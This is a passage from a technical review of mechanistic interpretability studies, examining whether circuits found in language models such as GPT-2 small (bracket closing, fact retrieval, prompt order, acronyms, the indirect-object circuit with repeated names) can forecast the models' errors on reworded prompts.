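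Freezing parts at a training-data average avoids one weakness of patching. In one of the 20 tasks, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. An average over all the training data contains no particular name, so the search has to keep that part.

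### How the bracket circuit works

In the bracket task, the model reads an unfinished list and has to close it. A flat list such as "[5, 3, 11" needs "]", and a nested list such as "5, 3, 11" needs "", which is a single token in this model's vocabulary. The circuit has three steps:

1. **Detect.** An open bracket activates a detector channel, and other tokens do not.
2. **Average.** An attention head in layer 2 spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. Its output is therefore the average of the detector over the whole context. The head writes this average into one channel, which Gao and colleagues interpret as the depth of the list.
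3. **Apply a threshold.** A head in layer 4 uses the average as its query. If the average is low, the head's attention goes to an attention sink, a built-in score that competes with the tokens and adds nothing to the output. If the average is high enough, the head attends to the tokens instead and raises the score of "]]".

Gao and colleagues draw this circuit with seven nodes and four edges. To make it this small, they removed parts that seemed redundant, such as a second attention layer that amplifies the average, and rescaled two of the remaining activations to compensate. They say they are "reasonably confident" in the three steps.

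The weakness is in step 2, where the head averages over tokens instead of counting open brackets. With *k* open brackets among *n* tokens, it writes a number proportional to *k*/*n*. The correct closing depends only on how deeply the list is nested, so the circuit gives the right answer only while *n* stays in a suitable range.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the detector is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model writes "]]" when the average is above 0.07.

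| Prompt (invented numbers) | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.050 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | ]] | ]] |
| Nested list with more elements | 2 | 40 | 0.050 | ] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment containing "[" | 2 | 26 | 0.077 | ]] | ] |
| Flat list after the same comment without "[" | 1 | 26 | 0.038 | ] | ] |

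The first forecast (third row) is that the circuit will classify this nested list as flat from 29 tokens on, because the signal shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* as the list gets longer. The second (fourth row) is that a stray open bracket earlier in the file will make the circuit classify a flat list as nested.

### What happened when they ran the model

Gao and colleagues tested both forecasts on the full, unablated model. To test the stray bracket, they put the comment "# Don't get distracted: [" on the line above a flat list of five numbers, and the model closed the list with "]]". To test dilution, they varied the length of a nested list up to about 70 elements, and the model wrongly preferred "]" on the longer lists. The channel that holds the average weakened as the lists grew, and Gao and colleagues report that the errors tracked its value exactly.

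Using the full model matters because the remainder *r*, the contribution of everything outside the circuit, could have corrected these mistakes, for instance through a component that tracks context length. It did not correct them, at least on these prompts.

Gao and colleagues also found that long lists mislead dense models of similar ability. This suggests that dense models average in a similar way, which addresses some of the doubt about whether sparse models are informative about ordinary ones. It's weaker evidence than a circuit would be, because a dense model might fail on long lists for another reason. The dense models are also weak by current standards, since they only had to match small sparse models trained on simple code.

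The forecasts seem to have come before the tests. Gao and colleagues reason from the circuit to the failure and say they found the long-list failure by using the circuit. But they report two successes, not a hit rate over a list of forecasts fixed in advance, and they don't compare the circuit with a simpler predictor. A programmer who had never seen the circuit might well have guessed that long lists and unmatched brackets would cause trouble.

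The mechanism also implies things that a programmer would probably not guess, and these would make a harder test:

- A nested list that grows by adding rows gains an open bracket with each row, so it should suffer much less from dilution than a list of the same length with one long row.
- A long comment without brackets should harm a nested list as much as the same number of extra list tokens.
- A stray bracket should sometimes *help*. In the invented numbers, the nested list of 40 tokens fails with an average of 0.05. If one of those tokens were a stray open bracket in a comment, the average would be 3/40, or 0.075, and the model would close the list correctly.

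All of these forecasts depend on knowing what the circuit computes. A reader given only a list of its seven nodes and four edges could not tell whether length matters without also knowing that one head averages and another applies a threshold. Gao and colleagues note that some channels in this circuit take three levels, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. They count such graded signals as a limitation, because an explanation then has to cover how strongly a channel responds as well as when. Here, though, the graded signal made the dilution forecast possible. Automated methods such as EAP-IG return ranked edges, so someone would still have to work out what the components compute before deriving a forecast.

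It's unclear how well this approach will work for larger models. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading models.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a production model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was studied breaking lines in fixed-width text. The model adds up token lengths to track how many characters the line already contains, and attention heads use this count to estimate the distance to the edge. As with the stray bracket, researchers both explained the mechanism and found text that makes the model miscount, in this case character sequences that they call visual illusions.

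Li and colleagues used attention patterns to predict which models would follow a rule, rather than which prompts would make a given model fail. Their approach also worked for models that turn English statements into questions. But it needs a population of trained models, so it offers little help to someone with a single model and a list of rewordings.

### Finding one fact in a long list

Prompts often contain a list of facts and a question about one of them, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" Reordering the facts doesn't change the right answer, but it may change the model's answer, depending on how the model finds the fact. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied this in nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of up to 20 facts.

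Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that models use a *positional* mechanism, in which the model locates pie in the second fact, then retrieves the name from that fact. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add two others. In the *lexical* mechanism, the model uses the word "pie" in the question to find the name paired with it. In the *reflexive* mechanism, the model retrieves a pointer directly to the answer word.

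The reflexive mechanism is useful because a token cannot attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", "Tim" comes before "tea", so the model cannot store anything about tea at "Tim", and a search for a name labelled "tea" would find nothing. The model can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea" and follow it when asked who loves tea.

On an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms give the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them by patching the activity at the last token of a second prompt into the original one:

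- Original prompt: the facts pair Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, in that order, and the question is what Tim loves.
- Second prompt: the facts pair Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

| Mechanism | What the patch carries over | Answer on the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second fact | jam |
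| Lexical | The partner of "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | pie |
| No effect | Nothing | tea |

With 20 facts, the positional mechanism controlled the answer almost completely when it pointed to the first or last fact. When it pointed to the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from a neighbouring fact. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for this imprecision. The lexical mechanism dominated when the answer came last within its fact, and the reflexive mechanism dominated when it came first.

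Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three into a formula that gives each fact *i* in the list a score:

score(i) = w_P · N(i; P, σ²) + w_L · [i = L] + w_R · [i = R]

*P*, *L* and *R* are the places in the list that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. *N* is a bell curve centred on *P*. Its width σ depends on *P*, so the curve can be narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights *w* set the strength of each mechanism, and *w_L* and *w_R* can vary across the list.

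They fitted the formula to patched runs of a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The task used facts about a music festival, such as "John performed rock music on the piano". They held back 15% of the 8,000 combinations of *P*, *L* and *R* for the final test. The table shows how similar the formula's probabilities are to the model's, with 1 meaning identical.

| Formula | Answer first in its fact | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
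|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Every fact equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The row for exact position shows that an account that is correct for short lists can give bad forecasts for longer ones. Lists of two or three facts supported this account well, but nearly every fact in them is at one end or the other. On 20 facts, it does worse than assuming that the model picks a fact at random.

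The full formula predicts combinations that Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not use to fit it. This is a real test, but a less demanding one than the bracket forecasts passed, because the researchers estimated the weights from the model's own outputs on the same template. Each target was also an average over 150 patched runs, so the formula predicts typical responses rather than the answer to a particular prompt.

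The larger difference is between patched runs and ordinary reordering. If someone moves a fact from first to tenth place, all three mechanisms still point to it. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism point to the same fact as one of the others, the model consistently chose that fact. So for most reorderings, the forecast is that the answer stays the same.

The formula suggests where errors should appear if the other two mechanisms weaken. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the question is about the tenth fact. The positional mechanism gives that fact a score of 3.0 and each neighbour 2.8, while the lexical and reflexive mechanisms add 5.0 to the tenth fact alone. Counting only these three facts, the model picks the right one 99% of the time. If the extra 5.0 shrinks to 0.3, the model is right only 45% of the time and otherwise picks a neighbour. Moving the same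 fact to the start of the list, where the bell curve is narrow, should then correct the answer.

There is some evidence that the mechanisms weaken in longer prompts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the facts. The mix of mechanisms stayed much the same until the prompt was about ten times as long. With more padding, the lexical mechanism declined, and at 10,000 tokens the positional signal had nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first fact. They suggest that this may explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long prompts. That is plausible, but they measured the mechanisms with patches. The direct test would be to shuffle the facts in long, unpatched prompts and see whether the wrong answers come from neighbouring facts.

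They also tested rewording on two of their ten tasks. They wrote 12 ways to phrase each fact, such as "is stored in box", "was left in box" and "ended up in box", and chose one at random each time. Two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, showed the same mix of mechanisms as before. This supports a forecast that such rewording will not change how the model finds the facts. The rewordings were mild, though, and always kept the words in the same order within a fact.

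### What follows from causal attention alone

Some forecasts about order need no circuit at all. Because attention only runs backwards, a restriction known as causal attention, the model's internal state at token *t* depends only on the text up to that point:

h_t = f(x_1, …, x_t)

If a prompt gives the question and answer options before a passage, the states at the option tokens are mathematically guaranteed to be the same whatever the passage contains. If the passage comes first, those states can depend on it.

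Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four-option reading-comprehension questions, placing the passage either before or after the question and options. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, which was hardly better than with no passage.

Ok and Lee saw this gap first and then looked for its cause, so they did not predict it from causal attention. Causal attention alone could not have predicted it, because whichever comes first, the passage or the question, is processed without access to the other. Putting the question first also lets the model use it while processing the passage, which many people would expect to work better. The final token can attend to everything in either order. Ok and Lee's explanation therefore also requires that models mainly compare the options with the passage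 *at the option tokens*, and do it poorly if they have to leave it to the last step.

Ok and Lee tested several forecasts from that claim against two rival explanations. The first was that models see more passage-first prompts in training. If so, instruction-tuned models, which should have seen more of them, would have a larger gap than base models. The gaps were nearly equal, at 14.1 points for instruction-tuned models and 14.7 for their base models. Five worked examples in the question-first format also raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The second explanation was that models forget the options while they read the passage. But the models could repeat the options correctly 94.7% of the time when the passage came last and 93.5% when it came first.

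For their own explanation they changed what the option tokens could use:

| Change | Forecast | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage first, but options blocked from attending to it | Falls | 69.3% | 42.5% |
| Passage last, but with option states patched in from the passage-first run | Rises | 54.5% | 60.5% |
| Passage last, with the options repeated after it | Rises | 54.5% | 62.8% |

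All three results go in the forecast direction. Patching closes 40% of the gap and repeating the options closes 56%, so the account explains perhaps half of the effect. The first result, from blocking the options from the passage, is larger than the account can explain. The block should at worst make the passage useless, which would leave accuracy near the 54.5% that models reach without it, but accuracy fell 12 points below that. The block must have disturbed the models in some other way, so it is poor evidence about the pathway's normal role.

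Causal attention does not fully explain why the gap was 22.4 points when the right answer was option A but 9.9 points when it was option D. If the passage comes last, causal attention hides it from D as completely as from A, even though D is closest to the passage, as Ok and Lee point out. Something else must contribute, perhaps a bias towards D when a model cannot use the passage.

Models without causal attention should show no gap, and this forecast mostly held. The gap was 2.3 points for Flan-T5, which reads the prompt in both directions, and near zero for Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that also attends in both directions within blocks of text. FalconMamba, which reads strictly from left to right without attention, had a gap of 18.5 points, which suggests that one-way reading matters more than attention. Ok and Lee also found no gap in older models such as BERT, but this may mean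 little, because a model that is close to guessing will do equally badly in both orders.

Ok and Lee scored the open models by comparing the probabilities of the four option letters, a type of scoring that Hua and colleagues blame for inflated estimates of prompt sensitivity. However, the effect of passage order does not seem to be an artefact of this scoring. Ok and Lee also tested Gemini 3 Flash on its written replies, and its accuracy was 87.4% with the passage first and 75.5% with the passage last.

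They also forecast that reasoning step by step would narrow the gap, since the reasoning comes after the whole prompt and can draw on all of it. In Gemini the gap shrank from 11.8 points to 2.0. In the open models it shrank from 14.7 to 7.5, but reasoning lowered accuracy in both orders, and lowered it more with the passage first. Answers with and without reasoning were also scored differently, so the open models' results support the forecast only weakly.

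Ok and Lee then extended the account to questions without options. They gave ten of the models a passage containing the answer and four similar passages without it, with the question either before or after all five. Putting the question last raised the score for word overlap with the correct answer by 15.1 points. The forecast was right, but it again depended heavily on an extra assumption, here that the question plays the role the options had before. Without that assumption, one could expect the question-first prompt to do better, because the model can use the question while processing the passages.

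Repeating the whole prompt avoids this difficulty, because each token in the second copy can attend to the entire first copy, including text that comes later in the prompt. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested this on models from the Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families. Repetition beat the ordinary prompt in 47 of 70 comparisons and lost in none. With reasoning switched on, it made little or no difference. That also fits this explanation, because a model that writes out its reasoning already has tokens that can attend to the full prompt.

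Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) derived a more specific forecast in *PARTREP*. They reasoned that repetition should help most with tokens that are hard to predict from the surrounding text, because the model cannot easily recover their content from it. They therefore repeated only the least predictable tokens. On eight benchmarks and three families of open models, this kept most of the benefit of full repetition while using 59% as much memory for stored tokens.

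These forecasts are the most practical so far and apply to far larger models than the bracket circuit does, but they are also the least specific. Causal attention is the same in every model that uses it, so it cannot explain why reordering hurts one model more than another. The results are also averages, so we cannot tell from a 15-point gap which questions will get a different answer. A forecast from a circuit would have to do better on both points to be worth the effort of finding the circuit.

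### An early case: three-letter acronyms

Causal attention also plays a part in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, where García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied how GPT-2 small continues "The Chief Executive Officer (" with "CEO". They used 800 prompts of this form with three random nouns, as in "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", so that the model could not rely on memorised acronyms. A circuit of eight attention heads matched the full model's average logit difference of 2.22. The four most important heads, which they call letter movers, attend to the capital letter of the next word and copy it.

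To write the first letter, these heads need information about which word comes first. García-Carrasco and colleagues initially tested whether this information comes from the positional embeddings, the part of each token's starting value that encodes its place in the prompt. If it did, swapping the embeddings of the first and third capitals should have redirected the heads' attention, but the swap had almost no effect.

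García-Carrasco and colleagues' second idea relied on causal attention. Later tokens divide their attention among more tokens, so the share that goes to the first token tends to shrink and can serve as a measure of distance from the start. The researchers swapped these shares between the first and third capitals in the relevant heads, which changed the letter movers' attention far more than swapping the embeddings had. When they made both swaps together, the model's first letter changed, on average, from that of the first word to that of the third.

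Both ideas were forecasts that could fail, and one did, but they were about edits to the model's internal activity rather than new prompts. The prompts kept the same frame throughout, and the only change of wording, replacing the nouns with made-up words, gave the same results.

One could forecast from this mechanism that a long introduction would make the first letter of the acronym less reliable. In these prompts, the first capital is the third token and the third capital is the seventh, counting the marker that opens the text. If a head divided its attention evenly, the first token's share would be 1/3 (0.33) at the first capital and 1/7 (0.14) at the third. After an introduction of 50 tokens, the shares would be 1/53 (0.019) and 1/57 (0.018), which are hard to tell apart. The second and third letters should suffer less because the letters already written help the model find its place.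 The 800 prompts all begin with "The", so they cannot test this forecast.

In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the same researchers, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, used gradients rather than the circuit to find prompts that make the model fail. Their method searches for changes to a prompt that lower the score of the right answer until another letter scores higher. They note that people could inspect a circuit for weak points, but consider this slow and dependent on experience. Because the search treats the model as a whole, it would work equally well if nobody had found the circuit. The researchers used the circuit afterwards to measure which of its heads pushed the model towards the wrong letter.

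## The indirect object circuit when a name is repeated

Wang and colleagues used their circuit to look for prompts that would make GPT-2 small fail. The circuit marks "John" as the wrong answer because the name occurs twice. They reasoned that the model should do worse if "Mary" also occurred twice, so they added a short sentence to their usual prompts, as in "John and Mary went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". The right answer is still "Mary". For comparison, they wrote versions in which the extra sentence was about John.

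| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The forecast was right about the direction of both effects. An extra mention of Mary cut the logit difference by about two thirds, while an extra mention of John raised it slightly. Someone who had never seen the circuit might well have expected another mention of Mary to make "Mary" more likely, since a name that has just come up in a text often comes up again. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts are simple enough that someone could have found them without the circuit, given enough effort.

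They did not predict how large the effect would be. If the model followed the three-step algorithm literally, it would remove both names and favor neither, so it should rank the wrong name higher about half the time. It did so on less than a quarter of the prompts, and nothing in the circuit indicates which ones. Even so, errors are far more common here than on ordinary IOI prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), which tests the published circuit on the model's mistakes, found only 640 mistakes in 60,000 ordinary prompts.

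Wang and colleagues wanted to rule out that any extra sentence would have the same effect, but their control sentence adds a third "John", which should itself make the model less likely to answer "John". The control could therefore hide some harm done by the extra length. A sentence that named nobody, such as "It was a sunny day", would have isolated the effect of length. Length seems unlikely to explain much of the drop from 3.55 to 1.23, but it could explain some of it.

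### Two forecasts, both wrong

Nainani and colleagues ran a fuller version of this test in 2024. They used 200 prompts of each of three kinds: ordinary IOI prompts, prompts that mention the recipient twice (DoubleIO) and prompts that mention the recipient three times (TripleIO). These examples follow the same patterns:

| Kind | Example | Mentions of John | Mentions of Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | 2 | 1 |
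| DoubleIO | John and Mary went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to | 2 | 2 |
| TripleIO | John and Mary went to the store. Mary was tired. Mary sat down. John gave a drink to | 2 | 3 |

A researcher who knew only the original circuit could forecast the model's response in two ways. One is to apply the three-step algorithm by hand. It removes every name that occurs more than once, which leaves no name to output for DoubleIO or TripleIO, so the logit difference should be near zero. The other is to run the circuit itself on the new prompts, with the rest of the model ablated, and assume that the full model will do the same. Nainani and colleagues did this and compared the result with the full model:

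| | Base | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step algorithm | Mary | No name left | No name left |
| Logit difference of the circuit alone | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Logit difference of the full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Faithfulness (circuit divided by model) | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

The model's preference for the correct name falls with each repeat but does not disappear. The algorithm underestimates this preference, while the circuit overestimates it. The circuit is closer for DoubleIO, with an error of 0.6 compared with the algorithm's 2.1. The algorithm is closer for TripleIO, with an error of 1.2 compared with the circuit's 1.9.

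The circuit also gets the trend wrong. Its logit difference rises by 0.45 from DoubleIO to TripleIO, while the model's falls by 0.89. A researcher who relied on the circuit would have concluded that a third "Mary" doesn't lower the model's logit difference. The algorithm doesn't predict the fall either, because it treats a name that occurs three times the same as one that occurs twice.

Rough probabilities make the size of the effect easier to judge. If we ignore every word except the two names, a logit difference *d* gives the right name a probability of

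1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This is about 97% for the base prompts, 89% for DoubleIO and 77% for TripleIO. For the circuit alone, it is 96%, 94% and 96%.

These percentages are approximate for two reasons. First, the model gives some probability to other words, so on ordinary prompts the right name gets 49% on average instead of 97%. Second, the formula is nonlinear, so converting an average logit difference gives a different result from converting each difference and then averaging. For example, two prompts with logit differences of 5 and −0.8 have an average of 2.1, which converts to 89%. Converted separately, they give 99% and 31%, which average 65%.

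We can estimate the effect of the curvature from Wang and colleagues' results. Their prompts with an extra "Mary" had an average logit difference of 1.23, and the difference was below zero in 23.4% of them. If the logit differences follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1.7, and the average probability is closer to 70% than to the 77% that corresponds to a logit difference of 1.23.

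The two groups' results also differ. One extra "Mary" brought the logit difference down to 1.23 in Wang and colleagues' prompts but only to 2.118 in DoubleIO. With 200 prompts and a standard deviation of 1.7, chance would typically move the average by only about 0.1, so the difference probably comes from the wording around the names, which neither the algorithm nor the list of heads covers. Knowing how often each name occurs was therefore not enough to predict the size of the drop.

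### Why the circuit does better than the model

Nainani and colleagues attribute the circuit's high scores to a mechanism they call *S2 hacking*, where S2 is the second mention of the subject (the second "John" in these examples). The explanation depends on how researchers isolate the circuit. Wang and colleagues defined it by position as well as by head, so they kept the activity of the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John" and replaced it at other positions with an average over prompts with unrelated names.

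On an ordinary prompt this costs little, because "John" is the only name that repeats. On a DoubleIO prompt, the full model and the isolated circuit no longer process the same information:

1. **The full model detects both repeats.** The duplicate-token heads respond to repetition in general. Wang and colleagues found that two of the three also attend to earlier copies of a token in random sequences with no meaning. They should therefore respond to the second "Mary" just as they do to the second "John".
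2. **It suppresses both names.** Wang and colleagues observed that on these prompts the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as to the second "John". They can therefore turn the name-mover heads away from both names, which reduces the preference for "Mary".
3. **Ablation hides one of the repeats.** In the isolated circuit, the paths from the second "Mary" are gone, so the S-inhibition heads receive no signal that "Mary" has occurred before.
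4. **The circuit suppresses only "John".** The name-mover heads turn away from "John" and copy "Mary", much as they do on an ordinary prompt.

The isolated circuit is in effect solving the original task, with one "Mary" and two "Johns", whatever the prompt contains, so a third "Mary" doesn't hurt its performance. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue that the choice of ablation partly determines which task a circuit has to perform. Their main example is the same IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues specified as a set of connections but tested by ablating whole heads, a looser test.

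According to *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), faithfulness can also exceed 1 because some heads in the full model work against the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out does better than the model. That cannot explain much here, because the IOI circuit includes the two negative name movers that Wang and colleagues found. When they removed both heads from the circuit, its logit difference on ordinary prompts rose to 4.07, or 1.14 times the full model's. That ratio is far below the 2.586 that the intact circuit reaches on TripleIO.

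Bayat Makou and colleagues regard S2 hacking as an artefact of ablation that can inflate a circuit's performance. In S2 hacking the test removes too much of the model, but they found in their own copying task that leaving in too much can also inflate performance. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the search did not select. In the copying task, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

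The circuit's score on ordinary prompts also depends on the test. Variengien, a co-author of the original IOI paper, later applied a stricter method called causal scrubbing to the same circuit. It replaces the activity on every path that the explanation treats as irrelevant with activity from another prompt, in this case one with the same template but random names. The circuit kept about 50% of the full model's logit difference, compared with 87% in the original test. When Variengien also restricted how information reached the heads, it kept 22%. The results varied widely between prompts, and Variengien was unsure how to interpret them. But they suggest that many paths outside the circuit contribute even on the prompts where researchers found it, so a forecast made by running the circuit depends on the kind of ablation as well as on the circuit.

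### Why the model falls in between

The two forecasts are extreme cases of one calculation. Wang and colleagues measured what happens when the S-inhibition heads carry misleading signals about which name to avoid. They found that the logit difference was approximately

2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when it correctly points to "John" and −1 when it points to "Mary". The name signal is 0 when it refers to an unrelated name. With both signals at 1, the formula gives a logit difference of 3.3. On average, the formula was off by 7% of the normal logit difference.

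Now suppose that the heads send signals against both names, that a share *p* of the total is against "John" and the rest against "Mary", and that opposing signals simply cancel. The formula becomes

logit difference ≈ 3.3 × (2p − 1)

If *p* is 1, the heads suppress only "John" and the result is 3.3, close to what the isolated circuit produces. If *p* is 0.5, they suppress both names equally and the result is zero, as the three-step algorithm suggests. The full model's results correspond to a *p* of about 0.82 for DoubleIO and 0.69 for TripleIO.

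This is a simplification, since Wang and colleagues did not test partial signals, and the real heads may not combine them so neatly. But it shows that a researcher would have needed to know in advance how the S-inhibition heads divide their attention when two names repeat. On ordinary prompts, these heads put about half of their attention on the second "John". Wang and colleagues say that they do not understand the heads' attention patterns, and that their analysis does not cover two repeated names because none of their prompts contained them.

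The mechanism could predict a drop but was too incomplete to predict its size. A better account would explain why the heads still favour the second "John", which might be because it comes later in the prompt than any "Mary" or because it is the subject of "gave". The two explanations predict different results for a prompt that places the sentence about Mary between "John" and "gave", such as "John saw that Mary was tired and gave a drink to". The model should do worse on this prompt if the heads favour the most recent repeated name, and about as well as before if they favour the subject of the verb.

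### Repairing the circuit

Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits again using the new prompts. The DoubleIO and TripleIO circuits have the same 26 heads as the original, plus 10 and 20 connections respectively. The added connections are new inputs to existing heads, and they allow the repeated "Mary" to affect the calculation. The new circuits' faithfulness was 0.765 for DoubleIO and 0.778 for TripleIO.

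The improvement is much larger for TripleIO than for DoubleIO. On TripleIO, the original circuit overshot the model's logit difference by 1.95, and the repaired circuit undershoots it by about 0.27. On DoubleIO, the overshoot was 0.60 and the undershoot is 0.50, so the repaired circuit is hardly closer to the model. However, the repaired circuits now get the trend right. Their logit difference falls from about 1.6 on DoubleIO to about 0.95 on TripleIO, and the model's also falls.

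Faithfulness scores partly hide this. Scores of 1.285 and 0.765 are almost equally far from 1, though the first looks like a modest excess and the second like a clear shortfall. Someone who only wanted large scores would prefer the original circuit in both cases.

### The order of the names

The three-step algorithm depends only on how many times each name occurs, so changing "John and Mary" to "Mary and John" should not affect the result. Nainani and colleagues found that the order did matter on DoubleIO prompts, an effect that was not in either forecast. They link it to head 2.2, which is in the third of GPT-2 small's 12 layers (layers are numbered from zero).

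Wang and colleagues had already classified head 2.2 as one of the circuit's two previous-token heads, which record at each token which token came before it. On ordinary prompts, removing it lowered the circuit's logit difference from about 3.1 to 2.28, so it was fairly important, but no one had described a role for it that depended on the order of the names. The evidence for such a role is still limited to the size of the head's effect and the tokens it attends to, and Nainani and colleagues leave closer study to future work.

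One possible explanation is that different words follow the two names. In "John and Mary went", "and" follows "John" and "went" follows "Mary". Reversing the names swaps the words that follow them. On an ordinary prompt, only the record next to the first "John" matters, but when both names repeat, the records next to both names may matter. If head 2.2 writes one record more strongly, the order could favour one name over the other. This is a guess made after seeing the result, and it would have been much harder to make beforehand.

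Other studies have found that name order also matters on ordinary IOI prompts. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) notes that earlier work did not distinguish the two orders, and finds subtle differences between their circuits. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt, and in GPT-2 small these circuits split cleanly into two groups by name order. GPT-2 small nearly always gives the right answer in both orders, so researchers who looked only at its answers had little reason to suspect a difference. The difference may show up in the answers only when another change, such as a second "Mary", has weakened the model's preference.

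### Reuse and prediction

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. When the recipient's name repeats, the model uses all 26 of the original heads, with additional inputs, and they do much the same jobs as before. This is a real finding about GPT-2 small, which could easily have used different heads. It also means that researchers' earlier work on what each head does still largely applies when the prompts change in this way.

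For prediction, it matters more that Nainani and colleagues found the extra connections by searching the model on DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts, when its answers to those prompts were already available. The original circuit did not include these connections, and nothing in it or in its faithfulness of 0.895 on ordinary prompts indicated that they would be needed. The remainder *r*, which the circuit leaves out, went from 0.37 on ordinary prompts to −0.60 on DoubleIO and −1.95 on TripleIO. Even when the model reuses the same heads, a forecast from the circuit can be far off, because a few missing inputs can change what the heads do.

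One defence of circuit analysis is that researchers should have based their forecast on their understanding of the heads, not on a fixed list of heads and positions. Duplicate-token heads respond to repeated tokens, so a second "Mary" should activate them, and anyone who thought this through would have added the missing inputs before running anything. Wang and colleagues arrived at their adversarial prompts in much this way, and they were right about the direction of the effect. But this reasoning would not have predicted the size of the drop or the effect of name order. It also has to be done by a person for each new kind of prompt, because an automated search for edges doesn't do it.

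The repaired circuits allow a fairer test. If the second set of ten connections plays the same role for the third "Mary" as the first set does for the second, a researcher could add ten more for a fourth "Mary" and predict the logit difference before running the model. The second "Mary" lowered the logit difference by 1.37 and the third by 0.89, about two thirds as much, so simple extrapolation suggests that a fourth would lower it by another 0.58, to about 0.65. The extended circuit would have to come closer to the model's actual result than this estimate does, and preferably also predict which order of names produces the larger drop.

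## Running and comparing circuits across wordings

The repeated-name experiments covered one kind of change to one task in GPT-2 small. Researchers have since compared many more prompt variants in two ways. Some find a circuit on one variant of a task, run it on another, and measure how much of the model's behaviour it still recovers. Others find a separate circuit for each prompt or template and compare the circuits' parts. Neither method requires explaining what the parts do, so neither produces a forecast, but both are relevant because a forecast from a circuit assumes that the circuit still accounts for the model's answer after the wording changes.

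### Circuits run on other variants

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, *sequence completion* and *entity binding*. In sequence completion, the model continues a repeating list of names. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model says what one box contains. The variants differed in phrasing, order, number of items or type of name. Rai and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges, then ran it on variants that differed from that one in a single respect. They excluded tasks on which a model was too often wrong, which left 136 pairs of variants.

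A circuit's faithfulness depends partly on which prompts happen to be in the test set, so a small drop may mean nothing. To measure this, Rai and colleagues drew two random samples, with replacement, from a variant's 200 test prompts. They ran the variant's own circuit on both samples and recorded the difference in faithfulness. They did this 2,000 times and took the value that 95% of the differences stayed below, which they call the noise floor. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points. A transfer from variant *i* to variant *j* fails if

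f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ) > max(εᵢ, εⱼ)

Here f is faithfulness, Cᵢ is the circuit from variant *i*, Dⱼ is the test set of variant *j*, and ε is a variant's noise floor. The circuit from variant *i* must therefore be nearly as faithful on variant *j* as the circuit that EAP-IG finds there.

Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. Counting each direction separately, 172 of 272 transfers succeeded, or 63%. Rai and colleagues treat only the 7 pairs that failed in both directions as evidence that the model uses different mechanisms. When transfer works in one direction, one circuit may be a more complete version of the other.

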